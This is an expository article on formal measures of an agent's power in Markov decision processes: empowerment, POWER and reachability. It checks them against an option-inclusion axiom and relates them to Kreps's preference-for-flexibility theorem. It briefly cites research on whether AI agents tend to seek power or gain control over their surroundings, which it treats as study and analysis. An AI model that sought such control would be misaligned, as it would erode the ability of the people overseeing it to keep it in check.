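# Option-set inclusion and dominance axioms for formal measures of power

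## What are power measures, and what does the inclusion axiom ask of them?

A power measure is a formula that assigns a number to an agent's situation, meant to express how much the agent could bring about from there. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a software program. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have proposed several such formulas since 2005. Some wanted a general drive for machines that have no assigned task. Others wanted to work out when a machine will try to gain control of its surroundings, or to stop it from permanently closing off possibilities. The formulas come from different branches of mathematics and do not always agree. One way to judge them is to state a condition that any acceptable measure should meet and check each formula against it. The inclusion axiom is perhaps the simplest such condition.

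Room A has two exits, one to a garden and one to a street. Room B has the same two exits and a third, to a library. The rooms are otherwise identical. Every door opens easily and is certain to lead to its place, and nobody else cares which one the occupant takes. A person in room B can do everything a person in room A can do, and can also leave through the library door, so a measure of power that scored room A higher would seem mistaken.

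The axiom generalises the rooms example to options, meaning futures that the agent can bring about. In its weak form, if the futures available at one state include all those available at another, the first state must score at least as high. The strict form adds that if the first state also offers a future that the second lacks, it must score higher. Whether one set contains another can depend on whether a "future" is a place, a probability distribution over places, or a whole course of events, but the rooms example is simple enough that this question doesn't arise.

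The case for the axiom rests on what philosophers call the dispositional view, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) adopt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The occupant of room B can achieve whatever the occupant of room A can, by walking through the same door and ignoring the library, so the third door does not reduce that ability. The argument assumes that the occupant is free to ignore the third door and that its presence changes nothing about the other two. Temptation, error and other people's reactions give reasons to doubt those assumptions.

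What an agent is able to do is also separate from what it is best for the agent to do. In an informal companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner describes a small environment with a fork, where one branch leaves the agent no further choice and the other leaves it one more. Turner writes that "any reasonable notion of 'power'" must rank the first branch lower. Yet when Turner draws goals at random from a certain skewed distribution, the branch without choices has about a 91% chance of being the best one to take. An agent can therefore have good reason to give up power, and this doesn't make a measure that follows the axiom wrong about how much power the agent had.

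The axiom is appealing but weak, because it compares two states only when one set of futures lies wholly inside the other. It does not rank a third room, with exits to a workshop and a chapel, against either A or B. The definition of power in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) allows for this gap. Oberman first ranks situations by containment alone, which leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a penniless traveller can each do things the other cannot. Oberman then allows any numerical formula that preserves this partial ranking, and counts both POWER and empowerment, defined below, among such formulas. If that is right, the two measures can contradict each other only over pairs of states that containment leaves unranked.

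The weak form is easy to satisfy, since even a formula that scores every state zero does so. The strict form rules that formula out, but it also requires every added future to raise the score, even a library for someone who cannot read. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, impose a related condition, that their measure of human power must increase strictly with the attainability of each possible goal. Their condition is based on goals, and they derive attainability from a model of how people actually behave. An added option is therefore guaranteed to raise power under their measure only if it makes some goal easier to attain and none harder.

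### States, rewards and optimal value

The formulas are usually defined on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the world that consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. Room A, room B, the garden, the street and the library are states, and taking the street door is an action. A policy assigns an action to every state. A state is terminal if every action in it leads back to that same state. Suppose the three places outside are terminal, so an agent that goes out to the garden stays there.

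A reward function R attaches a number to each state and stands for a goal, with high numbers for the states that the agent wants to be in. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step from now on is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 10 when γ is 0.9. The optimal value of a state s is the highest expected total that any policy can obtain from it:

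V(s; R) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s.

Suppose each room has reward 0.3, the garden 0.2, the street 0.5 and the library 0.9, again with γ = 0.9. If the agent reaches a place in one step and stays there forever, its time there is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9 times that place's reward. The best plan from room A is to go to the street and stay there, for a total of 0.3 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.8. The best plan from room B is to do the same with the library, for a total of 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4. If the library had the lowest reward instead, both rooms would have the same optimal value.

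Each policy also has a visit distribution, a discounted count of its visits to each state from a given start. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by that state's reward. The visit distributions available at a state are therefore enough to compute its optimal value for any goal, and Turner and colleagues use them to represent the agent's options.

### Three ways to put a number on options

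The oldest of the three measures is empowerment. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) were looking for one quantity that could guide any animal or robot in any surroundings. It seemed to them that a bacterium with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher social rank and a person with more money all have more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

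Simply counting actions will not do, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the path from an agent's actions to its later perceptions as a communication channel, and asked how much information the agent could send down it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write out the version for a particular state:

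Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from s.

A is the action, or a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance. S′ is the sensor reading afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible choices of A. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. Its largest value over all p(a) is the channel capacity, in bits. Because capacity depends on sensor readings, a door to a second garden that the agent cannot tell from the first does not increase it.

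Turner and colleagues start from goals instead of signals. They draw a reward function at random, find the optimal value of the state for it, and average over the draws. The plain average has two defects as a measure of power, in their view: it credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion, removes the starting reward and rescales what is left:

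POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s; R) − R(s) ], with the average taken over reward functions R.

In the example above, room B had an optimal value of 8.4. Subtracting the room's own reward of 0.3 leaves 8.1, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, here one ninth, gives 0.9, the library's reward per step. POWER is the average of such figures over a distribution of goals, so it depends on the distribution chosen. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal drawn puts all its reward on the same inescapable state, that state has the highest POWER.

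They also compare their measure with empowerment, and object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. The discount factor plays a similar role in POWER, and changing it can also change the result. In an example from Turner's essay, an agent can eat candy immediately, or wait and then either eat chocolate or hug a friend. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that cares only about the next step gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, while one that cares mostly about where it ends up gets the best of three, which averages 3/4.

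Discounted reachability was designed for a more practical purpose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents that finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path. They define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᵣᴺ ],

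where N is the number of steps until the agent arrives at y and γᵣ is a discount factor of its own. A state is reachable from itself with value 1. A place that the agent can reach for certain in two steps scores γᵣ², and a place it can never reach scores 0. One can also compute the quantity backwards from the target: the reachability of y from x is γᵣ times the expected reachability of y from the next state, under the best action. With γᵣ set to 1, delay ceases to matter, and what remains is the highest probability of ever arriving.

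Reachability is defined for a pair of states, so scoring a single state requires combining reachability values across targets. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's present state with a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. They calculate how much less reachable each state in the model is from the present state than from the baseline, count gains as zero, and average the results. The simplest score of this kind is the average of Reach(x; y) over a fixed list of targets y.

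### An agent with k exits

All three measures are easy to compute for an agent that can reach any of k terminal states in one step with certainty. Room A has k = 2 and room B has k = 3.

Each action determines the next state, so the mutual information in empowerment equals the uncertainty about where the agent goes. That uncertainty is greatest when all k places are equally likely, when it equals log₂ k. Room A therefore gets 1 bit and room B about 1.58. Salge and colleagues prove that in any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. The measure that Heitzig and Potham derive from their axioms also assigns log₂ k to a person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty.

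For POWER, let each state's reward be drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the exit with the highest reward and stays there. The formula removes the starting reward and rescales, which leaves only that highest reward for any γ. With k exits, the chance that all k rewards fall below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). Room A's POWER is therefore 2/3, and room B's is 3/4.

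Every exit is one step away, so its reachability is γᵣ. If the fixed list of targets is the garden, the street and the library, the average reachability is 2γᵣ/3 from room A and γᵣ from room B. The list has to be the same for both rooms, because averaging over only the exits each room has would give γᵣ for both.

| Exits | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Average reachability of the three places, γᵣ = 0.9 |
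|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3/4 | 0.9 |

Every column rises, so all three measures satisfy even the strict form of the axiom here. Average reachability gains the same amount with each door, while POWER gains less each time. The third door, to the library, adds 1/12 to POWER, because the library has a one in three chance of drawing the highest reward, and when it does, it beats the better of the other two places by 1/4 on average. An agent with a single exit has zero empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, because it still collects the average reward of the one place it can go. These differences don't affect whether the measures satisfy the axiom, which concerns only the order of the scores. The measures agree largely because every exit in this example is certain, distinct from the others and one step away.

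### Two meanings of "dominance"

The word "dominance" has opposing senses in this literature and in the economics of ranking sets. Oberman uses it for the order based on containment, in which one state dominates another if its set of futures includes the other's. Oberman shows that this is equivalent to the first state having an optimal value at least as high as the second's for every reward function. In this sense, an extra option can never count against a state.

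Economists use "dominance" for a rule about adding single items to a set. As *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) states it, adding an item better than everything in a set must improve the set, and adding an item worse than everything in it must make the set worse. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) calls this rule the Gärdenfors principle, which avoids the ambiguity of "dominance".

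The second half of the Gärdenfors principle contradicts even the weak form of the inclusion axiom. If x is better than y, the principle requires {x, y} to rank strictly below {x}, but the axiom requires {x, y} to rank at least as high as {x} because it contains {x}.

Barberà and colleagues trace such differences to who picks from the set. If chance picks, {x, y} is a lottery, and anyone who prefers x to y would rather have x for certain. If x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, for example, a fair coin toss between them is worth only 1/2. If the agent picks and cares only about the outcome, it takes x either way, so {x} and {x, y} tie, which satisfies the weak axiom but not the strict one. The larger set is strictly better if the agent values the freedom to choose, or if it cannot rule out that its tastes will change or x will become unavailable before it has to decide. In the example of the rooms,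 the agent picks. A trapdoor in room B that might drop the occupant into a cellar would make the room worse, but this wouldn't violate the inclusion axiom, because the axiom covers only options the occupant can choose, such as the exits, and falling through a trapdoor isn't one.

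## When do one state's futures contain another's?

Room B was easy to rank above room A because two of its doors led exactly where room A's doors led, in one step and without fail. In most environments, an agent may need several steps to get somewhere, may arrive only by luck, and may pass through other states on the way. A definition of "future" must specify which of these differences count. The inclusion axiom requires rankings that make little sense if the definition ignores too many differences, but it requires nothing if the definition counts so many that no state's futures ever contain another's.

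### Reachable states

The loosest definition treats a future as a state the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues call a state reachable after an action if the agent has a positive probability of getting there. The same test works for a starting state, which counts as reachable from itself. One state's futures then contain another's if every state reachable from the second is also reachable from the first.

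Under this definition, a state can have more futures just because it comes one step earlier. Suppose the only exit from a state s leads to a state s′, and s′ has two exits, to the terminal states t₁ and t₂. An agent at s can reach all four states, while an agent at s′ can reach only three because no path leads back to s. So s has strictly more futures than s′, even though the only choice in the environment is between t₁ and t₂, and the agent at s has to wait a step to make it.

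The three measures do not all rank this pair the same way. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 for both reachability and rewards, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. From s′, the agent moves to the better terminal state and stays there, so POWER is 2/3, as in room A. From s, it first spends a step in s′, which has an average reward of 1/2. The POWER formula gives that step a weight of 0.1 and the better terminal state a weight of 0.9, so POWER is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65. One-step empowerment is zero at s, where every action has the same result, and 1 bit at s′. The reachabilities of s, s′, t₁ and t₂ are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81 from s, and 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.9 from s′.

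| Measure | At s | At s′ |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.65 | 0.667 |
| One-step empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Average reachability of the four states | 0.88 | 0.70 |

If reachable states were the right test, POWER and empowerment would both violate even the weak form of the axiom. It would be odd to call that a fault, since every choice s offers is available sooner from s′. Average reachability passes only because its targets include s itself, which is perfectly reachable from s and unreachable from s′. If the targets were only t₁ and t₂, the averages would be 0.81 at s and 0.9 at s′.

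The definition also treats places reached by chance the same as places reached by choice. Imagine a room C whose only exit is a revolving door that lets people out into the garden or the street with equal probability. Apart from the rooms themselves, the reachable places are the same as from room A. Each room's futures would then contain the other's, and the weak axiom would require equal scores. But only the occupant of room A decides where to go, so POWER is 2/3 in room A and 1/2 in room C, and empowerment is 1 bit in room A and zero in room C.

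### Next-step distributions

Both problems disappear if we define a future as the probability distribution over next states that an action produces. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) calls these the child distributions of a state. Room A has two, garden for certain and street for certain, while room C has only the even split between them. In the delay example, s has one child distribution (s′ for certain) and s′ has two others, so neither set contains the other and the axiom doesn't rank the two states.

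That seems right, because which state has more POWER depends on the distribution of goals. The agent at s collects the reward of s′ on its way through. If s′ always had a reward of 1 instead of a random one, POWER at s would be 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, which is more than the 2/3 at s′.

The occupant of room A can also toss a coin, taking the garden door on heads and the street door on tails, and get the same distribution of outcomes as the revolving door. It therefore makes sense to let the agent mix its actions at random and to count every distribution it can obtain this way, in which case room A's futures contain room C's.

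Whether the strict form of the axiom applies can depend on whether mixtures count. In Turner's example, one state has three actions, which lead to x, to y, and to either with equal probability. Another state has only the first two actions. If mixtures don't count, the first state has an extra option, and the strict form requires it to score higher. But Turner proves that the two states have equal POWER at every discount factor, because no goal makes the random action better than both of the certain ones. If mixtures do count, the two states have the same set of futures and the strict form doesn't apply. From here on, next-step containment means containment with mixtures.

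Looking only one step ahead may seem short-sighted. But in an MDP, what an agent can do after arriving at a state doesn't depend on where it came from. An agent that can match the next step can therefore match everything after it. In terms of optimal value,

V(s; R) − R(s) = γ × max over actions of E[ V(x; R) ],

where x is the next state. If the next-step distributions at s contain those at s′, the maximum at s runs over a larger set. Random mixtures don't affect it, because the average of several numbers never exceeds the largest of them. So V(s; R) − R(s) is at least as high as V(s′; R) − R(s′) for every reward function R.

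### Visit distributions

A stricter definition treats the whole visit distribution as the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from room A to the garden and staying there gives one visit to room A and nine discounted visits to the garden. The same plan from room B gives one visit to room B instead of room A. No policy that starts in room B can produce the distribution from room A, because room A cannot be entered from outside. On this definition, room B's futures do not contain room A's, even though room B has an extra door.

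The same thing happens with any two different states s and s′, whatever their exits. Let the reward be −1 at s and 0 everywhere else. An agent that starts at s loses 1 immediately, so V(s; R) is negative. An agent that starts at s′ loses nothing on the first step. The worst that can happen to it is to arrive at s one step later, and from then on the discount factor shrinks its losses. Hence

V(s′; R) ≥ γV(s; R) > V(s; R).

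Starting at s′ is better for this goal, so s cannot offer at least as much optimal value as s′ for every reward function. The same argument with s and s′ swapped rules out the reverse. Turner proves a companion result by considering an agent whose goal is to visit s as much as possible. This agent always does strictly better starting at s than anywhere else, so for any two distinct states, neither state's set of visit distributions contains the other's.

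A measure could satisfy an axiom based on full visit distributions without meeting any condition on pairs of states. But the obstacle to inclusion is trivial, since it is only the initial visit to the starting room. Someone who hates room B has a reason to prefer room A, but this doesn't affect what the occupants of either room can do. POWER already leaves out the starting state's reward, and the visit distribution can leave out the initial visit in the same way. The plan to go to the garden then consists of nine visits to the garden from either room, and room B's futures contain room A's again.

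### The dominance order

Oberman defines power using full visit distributions. These count visits to state-action pairs, scaled by 1 − γ so that the counts sum to 1. The feasible set F(x) contains one such distribution for each policy available from x, including random policies. A utility function u assigns a number to each state-action pair. The order ranks x at least as high as x′ if F(x) contains F(x′), or equivalently if x has at least as much optimal value for every u.

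One direction of this equivalence is immediate. The optimal value at a state is, up to the constant 1/(1 − γ), the largest u-weighted sum of visits in that state's feasible set. If F(x) contains F(x′), the optimal value is therefore at least as large at x as at x′.

The converse depends on the shape of F(x). Because the agent may randomise, F(x) is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents or holes. Suppose some distribution f′ is available at x′ but lies outside this solid. Then some flat surface (a hyperplane) touches the solid and has f′ strictly on the other side. The direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards f′, is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. With that list as the utility function, f′ gives a higher total than anything in F(x), so x′ has the higher optimal value. Therefore, if no utility function gives x′ the higher optimal value, F(x)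 contains all of F(x′). The argument would fail without random policies, because a distribution can lie between the deterministic ones without giving a higher total than all of them under any utility function.

Oberman compares this order with the one that the statistician David Blackwell developed for experiments in the 1950s. This order also needs no probability distribution over goals. Oberman considers this an advantage because critics of Turner's theorems have argued that the conclusions depend largely on the assumed distribution.

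However, the order never ranks two different states of the same MDP, because the reward of −1 at the starting state is always a counterexample. Removing the initial visit fixes this. If rewards attach to states, one state then dominates another exactly when its next-step distributions include all of the other's, which matches a definition given earlier.

The equation for V(s; R) − R(s) already gives one half of this. For the other half, suppose that an action at s′ produces a next-step distribution d that no mixture of actions at s can reproduce. By the hyperplane argument, one can assign a number v(x) to each state x so that the average of v under d is higher than under any action at s. It remains to find a reward function whose optimal values are exactly these numbers. The following one works:

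R(x) = v(x) − γ × max over actions at x of E[ v(next state) ].

With this reward, v satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so V(x; R) = v(x) for every x. The best action at s′ then leads to a higher value than any action at s, so s does not dominate s′. Turner uses the same construction to work out which sets of policies can be optimal for some reward function.

If one state of an MDP dominates another at some discount factor between 0 and 1 after the initial visits are removed, it does so at every discount factor in that range, because next-step distributions don't depend on the discount factor.

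### Containment after relabelling

Even the repaired definition leaves out cases that look easy. Suppose each room has a private corridor between it and its exits. Room A opens onto corridor a, which leads to the garden and the street. Room B opens onto corridor b, which leads to the garden, the street and the library. Neither set of next-step distributions contains the other, because the two corridors are different states, even though room B still seems to offer everything room A does. A goal that penalizes corridor b heavily enough makes room A the better place to start. Removing the initial visit doesn't help, because the unwanted difference now comes one step later.

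Turner and colleagues use a looser test that covers this case. Before comparing two sets of visit distributions, they may swap the names of states in pairs. One set contains a copy of another if some such swap turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. Swapping room A with room B and corridor a with corridor b turns each of room A's two visit distributions into one of room B's three. The swap also turns the initial visit to room A into an initial visit to room B, so the initial visit doesn't have to be removed.

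The two sets need not share any states. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent at L₁ can stay there or move to L₂, from which it must return. An agent at R₁ can stay there or move to R₂, where it can either stay or return. The agent at L₁ can follow two patterns, staying put or going back and forth. The agent at R₁ can do either or settle at R₂. Swapping L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂ shows that R₁'s futures contain a copy of L₁'s. With independent uniform rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, POWER is about 0.59 at L₁ and 0.67 at R₁.

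When inclusion holds only after relabelling, R₁ is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as L₁ for every goal. For example, a reward of 1 at L₁ and L₂ and 0 everywhere else gives L₁ a value of 10 and R₁ a value of 0. However, the exchange turns any reward function that favours L₁ into one that favours R₁. Turner and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that R₁ has at least as much POWER as L₁ for most rearrangements of any bounded reward distribution.

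The original case for the inclusion axiom doesn't extend to copies. The occupant of room B can do everything the occupant of room A can do, because the same garden and street are outside. The agent at R₁ can't do any of the things the agent at L₁ can do. It only has a set of alternatives with the same structure, plus one more. If matching structure is enough, a room with doors to three locked prison cells contains a copy of room A. Ranking that room above room A is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which places are worth reaching, but unreasonable for anyone who knows that people prefer gardens to cells. Containment of copies is therefore a condition on how a measure should treat places whose value is unknown, and a measure can satisfy the inclusion axiom without satisfying this condition.

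### Adding an option to an environment

All these comparisons are between two states of the same environment. One can also compare a single state before and after the environment changes. For example, if a builder adds a door from room A to the library, one can compare room A with and without the door.

Inclusion holds here even with full visit distributions. The occupant starts in room A under both plans, so the initial visit is the same. Every policy the occupant had before is still available and has the same results. The new set of visit distributions therefore contains the old one, and optimal value is at least as high as before for every reward function, including those that penalise being in room A. The argument from a reward of −1 doesn't apply here, because it needs two different starting states. Corridors don't change the result, because every old route is still there.

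An option added at one state usually raises POWER at other states too, because it adds a future at every state from which the agent can reach it. If s′ in the delay example gains a third exit, to a new terminal state t₃, its POWER rises from 0.667 to 0.75. POWER at s also rises, from 0.65 to 0.725, although the agent has no new action there. This assumes that the addition does not change the other transition probabilities. If the library door let in a draught that jammed the street door, the occupant would lose some of the old policies, and the new set of futures would no longer contain the old one.

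The main results in Oberman resemble this kind of comparison. Oberman considers a person who consults an AI advisor and follows the advice a fraction ε of the time, and compares a single task state x at two levels of ε. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done alone, then for every utility function, the value the person can guarantee whatever the advisor recommends is no higher at the larger ε.

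Utility in this model depends on the task state and the action, not on ε, so no utility function can penalise a level of influence directly. The order can therefore rank x at one level against x at another. If utility could also depend on ε, the argument from a reward of −1 would apply again and the ranking would disappear.

### Do all measures agree where the order ranks?

Oberman claims that power measures can contradict each other only over unranked pairs. This is true by definition for any formula that assigns a number to each feasible set and never assigns a lower number to a larger set. POWER is such a formula when the two sets being compared share a starting state, because it averages the highest total in each set over goals and subtracts the same starting reward from both. The claim does not hold for empowerment.

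Take two versions of an environment with a starting state x, two other states y and z, and a discount factor of 0.9. In both versions z is terminal and action 2 leads to it. In the leaky version, action 1 leads to y for certain, but at every later step the agent has a 1/9 chance of slipping from y to z. In the split version, action 1 leads to y or z with equal probability, and y is terminal too. The discounted number of visits to y after action 1 is

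0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 8/9) = 4.5 in the leaky version,
0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 in the split version.

The remaining 4.5 visits go to z in both versions. The two feasible sets are identical, so every utility function has the same optimal value in both. But the feasible set does not determine one-step empowerment. In the leaky version, one-step empowerment is 1 bit because the action determines the next state. In the split version, it is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits, because an agent that tries to reach y fails half the time.

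Looking further ahead doesn't help. After n steps, an agent that began with action 1 is in y with probability (8/9)ⁿ⁻¹ in the leaky version and 1/2 in the split version. The leaky probability is 0.55 at n = 6 and 0.49 at n = 7, so the leaky version has more empowerment for up to six steps and the split version has more from seven steps on. The feasible set adds up visits over all times, while n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent is after n steps.

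POWER and one-step empowerment can rank a pair in opposite orders even when containment of visit distributions ranks that pair. If the leak is 1/8 per step instead of 1/9, action 1 yields only about 4.2 visits to y in the leaky version. If we count only visits to states, the futures in the split version then properly contain those in the leaky version. POWER with independent uniform rewards follows this order, at 0.583 in the split version and 0.578 in the leaky one. One-step empowerment reverses it, at 0.32 bits in the split version and 1 bit in the leaky one.

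The example also shows that containment between environments can depend on the discount factor, unlike containment between states of one environment. With the leak at 1/9 again and a discount factor of 0.5, action 1 gives 0.9 visits to y in the leaky version and 0.5 in the split version, so the leaky version has the larger set of state visits. With a discount factor of 0.95, action 1 gives about 6.1 visits in the leaky version and 9.5 in the split version, so the split version has the larger set. The split version's even chance of staying in y forever is better than the leaky version's certain but brief stay only if the agent is patient enough.

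An environment that only gains an option avoids this, because each old policy still produces the same entire course of events, so containment holds at every discount factor. The old action sequences also keep their effects at every step, which makes this a fair test for empowerment, because empowerment depends on those effects rather than on the discounted totals.

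## Why rank sets of options by the expected best choice?

Containment cannot rank a restaurant that serves steak and pasta against one that serves fish and pasta, yet most people could decide which to book. Economists model such decisions by having a person first pick a menu, meaning a set of options, and later pick one item from it. The first decision can show how much the person values keeping options open. The best-known theory of these decisions leads to a formula with the same form as POWER.

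### A preference for flexibility

The economist Tjalling Koopmans took up the idea in the early 1960s, while working on long-range planning. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described his paper *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962) as an attempt to express the idea formally. The study week took place at the Vatican in October 1963, according to Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*. In the discussion there, Koopmans imagined a planner who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might build machinery that suits many kinds of production, even though more specialised machinery would cost less if everyone knew what the economy would need. Koopmans thought the idea important in practice but hard to formalise, and admitted that his speculations had not gone far.

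*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) supplied a formal theory. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant today without knowing whether they will want meat or fish tomorrow. They may prefer a menu with both to a menu with either one alone. A diner who already knew what they would order would have no such preference.

Write A ≽ B if menu A is at least as good as menu B, A ~ B if they tie, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines them. Kreps assumes that the person can compare any two menus and that the comparisons are transitive. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, state the two remaining axioms as follows:

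1. If A contains B, then A ≽ B.
2. If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

The first is the weak inclusion axiom, applied to menus. The second is that an option that adds nothing to a menu must also add nothing when that menu is enlarged. For example, if pasta adds nothing to a menu of steak and fish, it must also add nothing to a menu of steak, fish and curry.

### Kreps's theorem

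Kreps proved that, when the number of items is finite, a ranking of menus satisfies these axioms exactly when a formula of the following kind reproduces it:

V(A) = sum over subjective states s of [ max over items x in A of U(x, s) ].

A subjective state s is a taste that the person might turn out to have. It is called subjective because it is inferred from how the person ranks menus. For the sum to be an expected value, U(x, s) must be the utility of item x under taste s multiplied by the probability of that taste. The formula takes the highest U(x, s) on the menu for each taste and adds these values, which gives the expected utility of the best choice.

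Suppose the diner will want either meat or fish, with probability 1/2 each. When the diner wants meat, steak is worth 12, pasta 6 and fish 0. When the diner wants fish, fish is worth 8, pasta 4 and steak 0. Multiplying by 1/2 gives the contributions to V:

| Menu | If the diner wants meat | If the diner wants fish | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pasta | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 | 4 |
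| Steak, pasta | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Fish, pasta | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Steak, fish | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Pasta is a compromise. Adding it raises the expected value of the best choice by 2 when the menu has only steak and by 3 when it has only fish, but by nothing when the menu has both.

Any such formula satisfies the axioms. A larger menu cannot lower the best utility in any state, so the first axiom holds. For the second, suppose that adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged. Adding B cannot lower any term, so every term must be unchanged, which means that in every state the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B. Adding C to A cannot make the best available item worse, so adding B to the larger menu also leaves the sum unchanged.

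The other direction requires building the states from the ranking. A menu is closed if adding any item from outside it would improve it. Adding every item that would not improve a menu makes it closed without changing its rank, because the second axiom guarantees that items that do not improve a menu individually do not improve it together. We then give each closed menu K its own subjective state, in which the items in K have utility 0 and all other items have the same utility w(K). A menu A has value w(K) in that state unless all of A lies inside K. Its total value therefore falls short of the maximum by the sum of w(K) over all closed menus K that contain A.

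We still have to choose the weights w(K) so that worse menus have larger shortfalls. We start with the best closed menu and work down the ranking. The shortfall of K is w(K) plus the weights of the larger closed menus that contain it. Adding any outside item to a closed menu improves it, so these larger menus rank strictly above K and already have their weights. We can therefore give K and any menus tied with it the same shortfall, large enough to exceed those of all better menus and to keep every weight from being negative. Nehring (1999) derives the theorem by a related technique, conjugate Möbius inversion, in a study of people who choose among actions whose resulting menus depend on outside events.

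Anyone whose ranking satisfies the axioms ranks menus as if they were thinking in terms of possible tastes, whether or not they actually do. So if a measure of power ranks all menus, satisfies the weak inclusion axiom, and treats useless additions as the second axiom requires, its ranking must have the form of an expected best choice.

### What the ranking doesn't reveal

The theorem guarantees that suitable subjective states exist, but many different collections of states can produce the same ranking. In the example, the construction can reproduce every value of V in the table with four states instead of two:

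| Subjective state | Steak | Pasta | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A menu of steak and pasta, for example, scores 3 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 8, as before. States 1 and 2 split the diner's taste for meat into two parts, and states 3 and 4 do the same with the taste for fish. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique's results imply that accounting for this ranking takes at least two tastes, or at least four if each taste can only divide the dishes into good and bad. We cannot infer from the ranking whether the diner has two possible tastes or four.

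It doesn't reveal probabilities either. Suppose the diner wants meat with probability 3/4, in which case steak is worth 8 and pasta 4, and wants fish with probability 1/4, in which case fish is worth 16 and pasta 8. The products of probability and utility are the same as before, so V is too. A strong but unlikely taste can have the same effect on the ranking as a weak but likely one.

Economists have removed some of this ambiguity by observing choices among a larger set of menus. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) let menus include lotteries, and represent the person as uncertain which of several expected-utility preferences they will have later. The set of those preferences is then essentially unique. The two versions of the diner, which have two and four possible tastes, now value some menus differently. Suppose the menu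 is pasta and a fair coin toss between steak and fish. With two tastes, the toss is exactly as good as pasta under each, so the menu is worth 5, the same as pasta alone. With four, the toss is better than pasta in states 1 and 3, and the menu is worth 1.5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 7.5.

Probabilities are harder to recover. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing representations cannot separate tastes from beliefs about them. To elicit those beliefs, Sadowski lets the ranking of menus vary with outside information. Ahn and Sarver use both the ranking of menus and the choices people later make from them. If people correctly anticipate those choices, the data determine both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities.

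The theorem also depends on every subjective state having a positive weight. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that if some states can have negative weights, a formula of this type can represent any ranking of menus, including one in which temptation makes a larger menu worse.

### Counting options

The simplest score for a menu, the number of items on it, is also an expected best choice. Each item x gets its own subjective state, in which x has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. A menu A scores 1 for each state whose item it includes, so V(A) is the number of items in A.

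Counting therefore amounts to assuming that, whatever the person's taste turns out to be, they will accept only one item and reject all the others equally. No item can then substitute for another, so two brands of the same mineral water count for as much as water and bread. In the diner example, pasta was worth less when the other two dishes were both available because it was partly a substitute for them.

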